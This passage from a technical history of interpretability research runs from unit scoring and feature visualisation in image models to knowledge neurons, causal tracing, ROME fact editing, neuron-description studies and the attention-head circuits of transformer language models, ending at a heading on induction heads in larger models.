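People who look through thousands of units will find some that seem meaningful, so hand-picked examples are weak evidence that single units are special. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that random combinations of units in image models looked just as meaningful as single ones. In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues used a score to assess units instead of relying on a researcher's visual judgment.

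They studied convolutional networks, the standard image models of the time. A unit in such a network applies the same small grid of weights at every position in the image, which produces a map of activations. Bau and colleagues collected images in which people had marked objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, mostly pixel by pixel, for 1,197 possible concept labels in all. For each unit they kept only the top 0.5% of its activations across all the images, scaled the resulting map up to the size of the image, and compared it with the marked area for each concept:

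> IoU = pixels in both areas / pixels in at least one area

Suppose a unit's area covers 1,000 pixels, the lamps cover 1,500, and they share 300. The score is 300 / 2,200, or about 0.14. Bau and colleagues called a unit a detector if its score exceeded 0.04. That threshold is low, since two areas of equal size pass it by sharing about 8% of their pixels. Still, an area covering 0.5% of all positions would score only about 0.005 by chance.

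Human raters checked the labels given to units in a version of AlexNet, an early image classifier, that had been trained to recognise places. In its last convolutional layer, they agreed with an earlier human description for 194 of 256 units. For those 194 units, they accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the human-written ones. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the automatic labels, because the list of concepts had few good words for simple colours and textures.

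To test whether single units are special, Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 activations, making each new unit a mixture of all the old ones. The next layer can undo the rotation, so the network classifies exactly as well as before. But the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. This contradicts Szegedy's finding and fits the idea of a privileged basis. It shows that neurons are much easier to interpret than random directions, though some other set of directions might be easier still.

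The method could find only concepts on its list. It also reported just the best-matching label for each unit, so a unit that detected two unrelated things would appear to detect only one.

### Making a picture for each neuron

Feature visualisation needs no list of concepts. It uses the network itself to construct an image that activates a chosen neuron strongly. The idea dates from 2009, and Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, made it work well enough to produce a recognisable picture for most units of GoogLeNet, a Google image classifier also known as InceptionV1. Their procedure was roughly this:

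1. Start with random noise and choose a neuron, or the same unit at every position in the image.
2. Shift the image by up to 16 pixels, rescale it by up to 5%, rotate it by up to 5 degrees and shift it again, all by random amounts.
3. Run the result through the network and compute the gradient, which gives, for every part of the image, how much the activation would rise if that part changed slightly.
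4. Change the image a little in the direction of the gradient, then return to step 2.

They repeated this 2,560 times for each picture. In simplified form, each round computes

> new image = old image + step size × gradient of the activation

Without step 2, the result is a fine-grained pattern that activates the neuron strongly but looks like noise to a person. Such patterns stop activating it when the image moves by a few pixels, while a picture of an eye still does, so the random shifts make an eye the more likely result. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert also described the image by its frequencies instead of its pixels, which made fine patterns grow more slowly.

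Everything in a generated picture is there because it raised the neuron's activation, which is the advantage of generating pictures over collecting photographs. For example, many of the photographs that most strongly activate one neuron in InceptionV1 show clocks, but the picture generated for that neuron shows only a curve.

A single picture can mislead too, because it shows only one extreme case. For another neuron, the procedure produced what looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. When the researchers generated several pictures at once and rewarded differences between them, some had no eyes, and the common element was fur. Photographs confirmed this, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. Researchers also have to choose how strongly to push the pictures towards realism, and a strong push makes it unclear what came from the network and what from the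 push.

These pictures gave neurons an appeal that attention weights and word lists lacked, because anyone could look at a picture and form a hypothesis about the neuron within seconds. The software was also easy to use. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah and Satyanarayan, 2018) announced Lucid, a free library with notebooks that reproduced the pictures at the click of a button.

But *Feature Visualization* already included a neuron whose pictures showed cats, foxes and cars rather than a single kind of object. The article concluded that neurons may not be the right units for understanding networks, but reported having "almost no clue" how to choose better directions.

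### Curves, dog heads and cars

By 2020 Chris Olah had moved to OpenAI, where his team spent thousands of hours studying InceptionV1. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, made three claims about neural networks:

- Their fundamental units are features, which correspond to directions and often to single neurons.
- Weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can study and understand.
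- Similar features and circuits form in different models and tasks.

They called the claims speculative and compared them to three that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, the last of which was badly wrong.

The main example for the first claim was a family of neurons that detect curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, with each neuron responding to a different angle. Generated pictures and the photographs that activated the neurons most both showed curves. Drawn curves activated the neurons at the expected angles, but straight lines and sharp corners did not activate them strongly. When the researchers rotated a photograph, one neuron gradually switched off as the next in the family switched on.

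*Curve Detectors* (2020), a follow-up article, studied one of these neurons, number 379 in layer 3b. Without seeing the activations, Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by whether they contained a suitable curve. Images that activated the neuron strongly nearly always had one. But strong activations are rare, and many images that activated it weakly had no curve that Cammarata could see. When images were weighted by how strongly they activated the neuron, those with clear or imperfect curves made up 55% of the total. The article attributes much of the rest to subtle curves that Cammarata missed, which is plausible but hard to check with one labeller. Tiny changes to a drawn curve could also change the activation dramatically.

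The second claim rested on reading weights. The curve neurons receive much of their input from simpler curve neurons in the layer before. Each connection between them is a 5 × 5 grid of weights, one for each relative position. Olah and colleagues found that when the two neurons respond most strongly to similar angles, the positive weights in the grid trace out a curve. When they respond most strongly to opposite angles, the weights along the curve are negative. The later neuron therefore detects a long curve by responding to shorter pieces at the right angle at each point along it.

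Suppose the five positions along an arch each have an invented weight of 2 and the other twenty each have −0.5. If the earlier neuron has an activation of 1 at all five arch positions and 0 elsewhere, it contributes 5 × 2 = 10. If it instead has an activation of 1 only along a straight five-position row that crosses the arch twice, it contributes 2 × 2 − 3 × 0.5 = 2.5.

The grids simplify the network slightly, since they combine two steps and ignore a nonlinear function between them. The team also did not understand many of the smaller weights. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) provided the best evidence that the team had understood the main part. In *Curve Circuits*, they set the weights of a small network by hand according to the team's account. Its neurons responded to drawn curves much as the originals did, which is the kind of test no study of attention maps had passed.

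A larger circuit recognises dog heads. Over several layers, separate neurons detect heads facing left and heads facing right, and the two groups inhibit each other. The circuit ends in neurons that respond to heads facing either way.

Other neurons were polysemantic. The neuron from 2017 turned out to respond to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues ruled out a subtle property shared by all three, because the generated pictures contained whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as distinct elements. They considered such neurons a major obstacle to studying circuits. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections.

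Olah and colleagues found a possible reason for polysemantic neurons in one circuit of InceptionV1. A neuron in the middle of the network detects cars by looking for windows above wheels. They found no equally clean car neuron in the next layer, where the car feature seemed to spread over many neurons that mostly detected other things, especially dogs. The network had already separated cars from other things, so this mixing was not simply a failure to tell them apart. They called it superposition and suggested that it saves neurons, since a later layer can still tell cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appear together. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) gave some support to the general idea. It applied sparse autoencoders to the same network and found that some neurons that had seemed uninterpretable help to represent interpretable features. Researchers returned to the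 car circuit in 2026 and interpreted it differently.

The team described their evidence for the third claim as anecdotal. They had seen curve neurons and one other family of low-level neurons in four image models, but had not compared circuits across models.

### Why Olah called it "mechanistic"

Most interpretability research on image models at the time produced saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that mattered most for a classification, usually by using gradients. They had the same appeal as attention heat maps and similar problems. In 2018, for instance, Julius Adebayo and colleagues showed that some popular methods gave nearly the same map after they replaced a model's trained weights with random ones.

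*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of the term "mechanistic interpretability", traces it to Olah's wish to get away from this reputation. Shortly before Olah left Google Brain, a senior colleague who had been put off by saliency maps told him that "all interpretability is bullshit". Olah wanted a name that would persuade such sceptics to take a second look. The new goal was to explain how a network's weights implement algorithms. The Circuits thread, a series of articles that began with *Zoom In*, made the term public. In 2021, the first paper in the next series compared the work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code.

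The name therefore made sense in computer vision, where saliency maps were the dominant method and studying circuits was a different approach. Saliency maps had never been as dominant in language research.

### Two communities studying language models

Language researchers began publishing analyses of recurrent networks around 2016. By 2020 they had studied word vectors, attention heads, probes and single neurons, and had argued at length about what each could prove. Their workshop, BlackboxNLP, first met in November 2018 and quickly became one of the most popular at the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). In July 2020, the ACL's main conference added a track for interpretability.

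Machine learning researchers from other areas could easily miss all this. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that at ICML 2020, a leading machine learning conference, more than three times as many papers cited the main computer vision conference as cited any ACL conference.

Several members of the Circuits team, which had studied vision models, moved to Anthropic and in December 2021 started the Transformer Circuits thread, a new series about language models. Many who joined them came from outside language research, and some from outside machine learning. They often came because they thought advanced AI might threaten human survival and that understanding it could reduce the danger. Until mid-2023, they mostly shared results on blogs, on forums such as LessWrong, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Some argued against publishing at all, because it might help others build more capable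 AI. As a result, many language researchers did not know this second community existed.

Saphra and Wiegreffe found that popular guides to mechanistic interpretability often begin their account of language models in 2021 or 2022. For a newcomer who relied on one of these, the debates about attention weights and probes had never happened. The effects show up in the attribution of methods:

- A well-known guide by Neel Nanda, a leading researcher in the newer community, credited activation patching to a 2022 paper on editing facts in language models. Two groups, led by Jesse Vig and Atticus Geiger, had applied it to neural networks in 2020.
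- Sparse autoencoders became a central method of the newer community in 2023. Language researchers had been making word vectors sparse and interpretable since at least 2018.
- Reading a model's intermediate predictions from its hidden states, known as the logit lens, drew the criticism that probes had drawn earlier: it doesn't show what causes the output.

These cases differ in how much was repeated. Activation patching was the same technique credited to a different source, whereas the sparse autoencoders of 2023 extended an old interest to the internal activations of transformers. Researchers from the earlier community were annoyed. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, complained that one 2023 paper ignored about five years of relevant work, and Jacob Andreas joked about "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again".

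In forum discussions, some members of the newer community accepted the criticism, and others thought "reinventing" was too strong a word. Nanda's guide avoided a technical definition and argued that the field differed in its culture and research taste. Nanda later put work through peer review to reach academics, and conceded that the community had tried to publish at conferences but not at the specialised language venues. Olah has since acknowledged that "mechanistic interpretability" became an umbrella term. The term now also covers gradient-based attribution methods, which it was coined to exclude.

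Saphra and Wiegreffe belong to the older community (Wiegreffe co-wrote *Attention is not not Explanation*), and much of their evidence about the dispute comes from social media posts. But the dates of the earlier papers are easy to check, and Saphra and Wiegreffe also credit the newcomers with much of the field's growth and popularity. The newer community's histories still tend to start with Olah. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, describes Olah as one of the first to try to work out systematically how models work internally, though he acknowledges that his time at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic influences his view.

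The two groups have since mixed more. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) brought together researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, several AI safety organisations and universities. Potts (2025) wrote *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* for a meeting of academics and company researchers that Anthropic and the start-up Goodfire organised.

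### What the image examples could not show about language

Feature visualisation works because an image can change gradually. Text is made of discrete tokens, so following the gradient leads to vectors that correspond to no text. Researchers who studied neurons in language models mostly had to go back to collecting the texts that activated each neuron most strongly, the kind of evidence that feature visualisation was meant to improve on.

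The curve experiments also depended on features of vision that language lacks. A curve has an angle and a radius, so a researcher can draw curves across the whole range of both and measure the neuron's response to each. For a neuron that responds to legal language, it isn't clear what to vary. The 5 × 5 grids were readable because the weights' spatial layout matched the shape of the thing detected. The weights of an MLP neuron in a transformer are a list with no such layout.

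InceptionV1 also had no attention heads. Its neurons take their input from the layer before, so researchers could trace how the model detected a curve back to the pixels, one layer at a time. An MLP neuron in a transformer can depend on any earlier layer and, through the attention heads, on other words. The work on vision circuits didn't show how to trace a computation through those connections.

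Research on recurrent language models and image models left open whether most neurons in a large transformer would resemble the curve detectors or the neuron for cats and cars. The single units found to track quotation marks or sentiment came from LSTMs trained on narrow collections of text. In *Zoom In*, the belief that a typical neuron is understandable came from long experience with InceptionV1, and the most detailed evidence concerned curves, which are among the simplest things an image model detects.

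## MLP neurons and the search for stored facts, 2020–2024

Most of a transformer's parameters are in its MLP blocks, which attention maps leave out. If the residual stream has d dimensions, each layer's attention block usually has four d × d matrices, or 4d² parameters, and its MLP block has two d × 4d matrices, or 8d². *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) proposed a way to interpret MLP blocks one neuron at a time.

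Each neuron u computes an activation nᵤ = g(x · rᵤ) from the residual stream x, and the block then adds nᵤwᵤ to the stream. Geva and colleagues call rᵤ the neuron's key. It detects a pattern, because the product x · rᵤ is large when x points in a similar direction to rᵤ. They call wᵤ the neuron's value. Multiplying it by the unembedding matrix gives a score for every word in the vocabulary, which shows what words the neuron makes more likely. (These keys and values have nothing to do with the ones in attention heads.)

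Suppose a model reads "The capital of Ireland is" and one of its MLP blocks has only three neurons. The numbers are invented, and g is ReLU.

| Pattern the key detects | x · r | Activation | Value's score for "Dublin" | Value's score for "London" | Added to "Dublin" | Added to "London" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Ireland | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Capital of any country | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
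| British politics | −2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The block adds 7.5 to the logit of "Dublin" and 1.5 to that of "London". Without the Ireland neuron, the two cities would tie. If real models worked like this, every fact would have a specific location where a researcher could look it up, delete it or overwrite it.

Geva and colleagues tested the idea on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. They picked 160 of its 65,536 MLP neurons at random and retrieved the 25 training texts that activated each one most strongly. Graduate students described any pattern they saw in at least three of the 25, and they found at least one for each of the 160 neurons. In the lower layers the patterns were mostly superficial, such as texts ending in "substitutes", while in the upper layers more of them concerned meaning, such as texts about television shows.

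The students, who saw only each neuron's strongest activations, also found an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron, so few neurons had a single neat description. The values fitted this account less well than the keys. If a neuron detects a pattern and promotes the word that follows it, the word it promotes most should match the next word in the text that activates it most. In layers 1 to 10 this almost never happened. In higher layers the rate reached 3.5%, which is low but far above the 0.0004% expected by chance.

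Single neurons also rarely determined a block's output. A typical text activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the block's top word was not the top word of any of its neurons. The Ireland neuron in the table is therefore an unusually simple example.

### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the neurons behind particular facts in BERT. They gave it sentences such as "The capital of Ireland is ___" and measured how much each neuron contributed to the probability of the right word. Because that probability doesn't change linearly with the activation, they raised the activation from zero to its normal value in 20 steps and averaged the slopes along the way:

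> attribution = normal activation × average slope

The attribution is roughly the probability that the right answer would lose if the neuron were silent.

Some neurons might score highly because of a sentence's wording rather than the fact it states. To filter them out, Dai and colleagues used about nine phrasings of each fact and kept only the neurons that scored highly on most of them. This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, out of 36,864. Facts about different relations, such as capitals and birthplaces, shared almost no neurons. The number per fact was small partly because Dai and colleagues adjusted the cut-off until the average was between two and five.

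Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, far short of erasing the fact. Doubling their activations raised the probability by 31%. To replace one answer with another, Dai and colleagues changed the value vectors of these neurons, subtracting the old answer's embedding and adding eight times the new one's. The new answer became BERT's top choice in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they changed random neurons.

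### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for facts without assuming that they belong to single neurons. Their method, causal tracing, is activation patching with a deliberately damaged input. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", it works like this:

1. Run the model normally, so that it predicts "Seattle", and record all its activations.
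2. Run it again with random noise added to the embeddings of "The Space Needle". The probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one activation, at one token and one layer, to its value from the normal run.

The indirect effect of that activation is

> P("Seattle") with noise and one restored activation − P("Seattle") with noise

Repeating step 3 for every token and layer produces a map of where restoring information helps. Meng and colleagues averaged these maps over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream in layer 15 at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of those points. At the same token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the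 last token of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction.

In a further test, Meng and colleagues froze the MLP blocks at the subject's last token in their noisy state. Restoring the stream in the lowest layers then stopped helping, while freezing the attention blocks had no comparable effect. They concluded that once the model has processed the subject's name, MLP blocks in the middle layers retrieve what the model has learned about the subject, and attention heads in later layers copy the result to the end of the prompt.

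### Rewriting a fact

If that account is right, changing the weights of one middle MLP block should change the fact. Meng and colleagues did this with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). Here the unit is no longer a neuron. ROME treats the block's entire second matrix, W, as the memory. The key is the whole list of neuron activations k, and the value is the block's output, Wk. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME needs a key, a value and an update:

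- The key k\* is the average of the activations at the last token of "Space Needle" when the name follows various short random texts.
- The value v\* comes from a search for an output vector that makes the model answer "Paris" while barely affecting how it completes "Space Needle is a".
- The update changes W so that k\* produces v\*.

Leaving out a correction for directions that many keys have in common, the update is

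> new W = W + (v\* − Wk\*) k\*ᵀ / (k\* · k\*)

For any key k, the edit changes the output by (v\* − Wk\*) multiplied by (k\* · k) / (k\* · k\*). For the Space Needle's key, k\*, this fraction is 1, so the output becomes exactly v\*. If k\* · k\* is 20 and another landmark's key has k\* · k = 1, that landmark's output changes by a twentieth as much. This is why the edit can leave most other facts unchanged.

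To measure this, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements to insert into a model. The table gives percentages for GPT-2 XL. The first two columns of results show how often an edit succeeds, meaning that the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the true one. The last column shows how often the true answer remains more probable than the new one for similar subjects that the edit should not affect.

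| Method | Edited statement | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on the change | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Editing a handful of neurons barely worked, while ROME was the only method in the comparison that did well in all three columns.

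The effects of editing were also easy to demonstrate, because people could see them in the model's text without interpreting a heat map. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, GPT-2 XL described him as known for "inventing the first vaccine" but still called the physicist Robert Millikan an astronomer, as it had before. Averaged over many facts, edits generalised best when made in the middle layers at the subject's last token, where tracing had also found the largest effects of the MLP blocks. Editing and tracing are quite different methods, and they seemed to locate facts in the same place.

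### Where tracing and editing disagree

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared tracing results with the edited layers fact by fact instead of on average. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, which has 28 layers. ROME and its successor MEMIT edit GPT-J's layers 4 to 9, but many facts had their largest tracing effects elsewhere, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

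Hase and colleagues found that tracing effects barely predicted how well an edit would work. In layer 6, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and the success of editing it there was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. If tracing showed where to edit, the correlation would be positive. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in ROME's success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. ROME succeeded almost everywhere except in the last layer, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But the result was much the same with other editing methods, which succeeded less uniformly, and with other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation.

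Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can override the original fact from a different layer, since the residual stream accumulates information across layers. Other critics have described ROME as inserting a "loud" fact that drowns out the old one. Either way, a successful edit shows that changing these weights is enough to change the answer, but not that the original answer came from them. The same caution applies to any study that uses editing to confirm where a fact is stored, including the work on knowledge neurons. Tracing may still correctly identify which activations contain information about a fact.

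*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied the search for knowledge neurons to grammar. In BERT, they found one neuron for the singular words "this" and "that" and another for the plural "these" and "those", in the same upper layers as the neurons for facts. Silencing the plural neuron also made "several" and "both" less likely, but it had the same effect on "scattered", which isn't a plural word but often comes before plural nouns. The neuron seems to track which words occur together rather than the grammatical rule. Silencing such neurons reversed BERT's choice between the correct and incorrect word in at most 5.2% of sentences.

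They also tested whether ROME's edits behave like changes in knowledge. After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". In larger tests, ROME succeeded at least 96% of the time on the edited statements but did much worse on reversed sentences and synonyms.

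The reversed sentences are a harsh test, because language models that learn "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". Meng and colleagues had also acknowledged that their edits work in only one direction. The failure on synonyms is harder to dismiss. Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP blocks store patterns of word use that don't amount to knowledge. Their conclusion depends partly on what counts as knowledge, but an edit that fails when "toothache" is replaced with "tooth pain" has changed much less than the Curie example suggests.

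### Facts spread over many components

Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind tried to explain, neuron by neuron, how MLP blocks look up a fact. They studied how Pythia 2.8B, an open model, completes prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" for 1,500 athletes in three sports. They narrowed the lookup to five MLP blocks in layers 2 to 6. After layer 6, a probe could easily read the athlete's sport from the residual stream at "Jordan".

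The team couldn't trace the lookup to particular neurons, or even to one of the five blocks. One hypothesis was that the earlier blocks give every full name its own arbitrary code, and the later blocks use the code to find the sport. An arbitrary code should contain no information about the sport, but the probe's accuracy rose steadily through the earlier blocks too. The team essentially gave up in late 2023, after more than six months of full-time work.

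In hindsight, the researchers thought there might be little interpretable structure to find. Knowing that Tim Duncan plays basketball doesn't help a model recall that George Brett played baseball, so the model needs something like a giant table, and nothing in training pushes it to arrange that table in a way people can read. The researchers also acknowledged that 1,500 facts were few compared with the roughly 50,000 neurons in the five blocks. They recommended treating this part of the model as a black box and studying how later layers use its output.

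In those later layers, attention heads have to move the fact to the end of the prompt, because the model predicts the sport several tokens after "Jordan". Mor Geva, who had proposed the key-value reading, studied this step in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023). Geva's team blocked attention between chosen positions and found that information from the relation ("plays the sport of") reaches the last token before information from the subject does.

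*Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) identified the heads involved in recalling facts in Pythia 2.8B. With the prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of", some heads attend to "Colosseum" and promote words connected with it, such as "Italy" and "Rome". Others attend to "country" and promote the names of many countries, such as "Italy" and "Spain", regardless of the subject. Some heads do both, and the MLP blocks at the last token also promote countries in general. The model answers "Italy" because all of these components promote it, though most of them could not produce the answer alone.

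They illustrate the principle with a model that decides whether a number is divisible by 6. One component adds 1 to the score for "yes" if the number is even, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and "no" always gets 1.5. For 12, "yes" gets 2 and wins. For 8 or 9, it gets 1 and loses. No component tests for divisibility by 6, so a search for one that does would fail.

Heads that read from the subject sometimes promote irrelevant facts. On the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them promotes "basketball". Chughtai and colleagues used a small set of hand-written facts, and they found early signs that heads reading from the relation depend more on the subject in larger models. Even so, their results fit poorly with the idea that a fact is stored in one place.

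### Can people describe most neurons?

A neuron might be worth describing even if it doesn't store a fact. In 2021, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the usual way of describing neurons, by reading the texts that activate them most, can be misleading. A BERT neuron's top sentences from one dataset often had an obvious theme, but its top sentences from another dataset had a different one. Each dataset covers only a narrow slice of English sentences, so a neuron with a complicated response can look simple within it. The patterns that Geva's students found in Wikipedia texts may have the same problem. Learned directions may have it too, since Bolukbasi's team also saw the effect there.

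Anthropic tried changing the model to make its neurons easier to describe. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual nonlinear function in the MLP blocks with

> SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

where x is the list of inputs to all the neurons in a block. The softmax makes the neurons compete. The inputs (4, 0, 0, 0) come out almost unchanged, but (1, 1, 1, 1) become (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). A feature that uses one neuron therefore passes through, and a feature spread over many neurons shrinks, which should encourage the model to give each feature its own neuron.

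In blinded tests, people could quickly suggest what a neuron responds to for 60% of the neurons in SoLU models, compared with 35% in ordinary models. The gain was smaller in the largest models. On its own, SoLU also made a model perform like one 30% to 50% smaller. Adding a normalisation step after it restored the performance, but this step rescales all the activations together, so features that SoLU had shrunk can become large again. SoLU may therefore have made some features readable by hiding others. Elhage and colleagues took this as moderate evidence for superposition, because models seemed to need the features that didn't fit into single neurons.

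In 2023, Wes Gurnee and colleagues measured how many neurons language models use to represent a concept. They trained sparse probes, classifiers that can use only k neurons, for more than 100 features in seven models. A feature may have its own neuron if the best single neuron (k = 1) predicts it as well as a larger group does, but it is probably spread across several neurons if accuracy keeps rising as k grows. In middle layers, they found neurons that seemed dedicated to general properties of the text, such as its language. In early layers, the models often represented a compound such as "social security" with a combination of neurons that each responded to many unrelated things.

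A week later, OpenAI published a much larger survey. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL. For each neuron, the procedure had three steps:

1. GPT-4 receives some texts with the neuron's activation on every token, and writes a short description of what activates it.
2. GPT-4 receives only the description and some texts, and predicts the activation on each token.
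3. The score measures how well the predictions correlate with the real activations. A perfect match scores 1, and unrelated predictions score about 0.

Just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3% of the total, had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. The vast majority scored poorly. A neuron with a low score may still be interpretable, since GPT-4 may have written a bad description or made bad predictions from a good one. But descriptions written by people scored only somewhat better, and still poorly.

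OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement of the work that even a high-scoring description captures only a correlation and might fail on unfamiliar kinds of text. Jing Huang and colleagues tested the descriptions more strictly in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023). They checked whether a neuron was active on all the texts that fitted its description and no others, and whether changing its activation affected how the model handled the concept. Even GPT-4's most confident descriptions had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect on how the model handled the concepts.

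By then many researchers had concluded that neurons were the wrong unit and had started training sparse autoencoders to find better ones. The title of *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) suggests that some have since reconsidered.

### Behaviour other than recall

Researchers searching for stored facts mostly used short prompts with a one-word answer that the model had memorised. Meng and colleagues noted that they had not studied logical, spatial or numerical knowledge, and Dai and colleagues left open whether models use stored facts in reasoning. In *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons*, Wang, Chen and colleagues later tracked knowledge neurons through the steps of reasoning problems and found that models sometimes fail to recall the facts they need and take shortcuts to an answer instead.

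A prompt can also contradict what a model has memorised. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick gave models the false statement "The capital of Poland is London" and measured how often they answered "London" instead of "Warsaw". An MLP neuron that promotes "Warsaw" explains at most the memorised answer, because "London" comes from the prompt.

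For many predictions, the model has no stored answer. After "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the next word should be "Mary", and the model can only get that name from earlier in the sentence, using attention heads. Heads were also more practical to study than neurons because, in the experience of Nanda's team, a narrow task often depends on a small number of heads but on a far larger and more diffuse set of neurons.

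## Circuits of attention heads, 2021–2024

Anthropic's interpretability team began its work on language models with attention heads, partly because it had made so little progress with neurons. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage and colleagues studied transformers with at most two layers and no MLP blocks. They wanted to look at attention heads in isolation because heads had no counterpart in the image models whose circuits Olah's team had studied. They also left out the MLP blocks because they had found it much harder to form hypotheses about MLP neurons, apart from some near the start of a model that respond to groups of short phrases with similar meanings. The paper calls leaving out the MLP blocks a major weakness, since they contain most of a transformer's parameters.

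Leaving out the MLP layers made the algebra much easier. If normalisation is also ignored, the softmax inside each head is the only nonlinear step left. A researcher can record the attention weights from one run and hold them fixed, which makes the logits a linear function of the input tokens that can be computed by multiplying matrices.

### Where a head looks and what it copies

A head has four learned matrices, which produce its queries, keys, values and output. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that these matrices only ever act in pairs. If QK stands for the product of the query and key matrices, and OV for the product of the output and value matrices, then (leaving out a scaling factor)

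> sᵢⱼ = xᵢᵀ QK xⱼ
>
> head output at i = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ OV xⱼ

where x is the residual stream, s the score and a the attention weight. The QK circuit determines where the head looks, and the OV circuit determines what it copies from there, which attention maps leave out.

In a one-layer model, x comes directly from the token's embedding, so multiplying QK and OV by the embedding and unembedding matrices gives two tables that cover every pair of tokens. One shows how strongly each token attends to each earlier token, and the other shows how much attending to a token raises the logit of each possible next token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries, but a researcher can search for the largest. Together, the largest entries from the two tables read like rules about three tokens, such as "if 'keep' came earlier and the current token is 'in', raise the logit of 'mind'."

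Splitting each rule between two tables causes predictable mistakes. Suppose a head raises the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". Attending to "keep" boosts both words whether the current token is "in" or "at", so the head must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in the tables. They also estimated that 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model did a lot of copying, which means raising the probability of the token they attend to.

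### How two heads continue a repeated sequence

In a two-layer model, a head in the second layer can use the output of a head in the first. If that output feeds into its queries or keys, it changes where the second head looks. If it feeds into the values, it changes what the second head copies, and the pair behaves like one extra head. In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues took apart, the important connection ran from one first-layer head to the keys of several second-layer heads. (They later found a bug in their code that had hidden some other connections, but this one held up.)

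The second-layer heads turned out to be induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. After "A B … A", they predict B. On the four tokens "A B C A", it works like this:

1. In layer 1, a previous-token head at each position attends to the position before it and copies that token's identity. The stream at position 2 now contains the information that the preceding token was A.
2. In layer 2, the induction head at position 4 forms a query from the current token, A. Its keys come from the information about preceding tokens, so the query matches the key at position 2.
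3. The OV circuit copies the token at position 2, which is B, and raises its logit.

Suppose the matching key gets a score of 5 and the other three positions get 0. The softmax gives position 2 a weight of e⁵ / (e⁵ + 3), or about 0.98. If the OV circuit adds 10 to the logit of a token that receives all the attention, B's logit rises by 9.8, and the logits of A and C rise by about 0.1 each.

None of this depends on what A and B are. Elhage and colleagues tested this on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, and the induction heads still attended to the right places. The example also shows how an attention map can mislead, because the induction head's map correctly links the second A to B but leaves out the earlier head that the link depends on.

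### Induction heads in larger models

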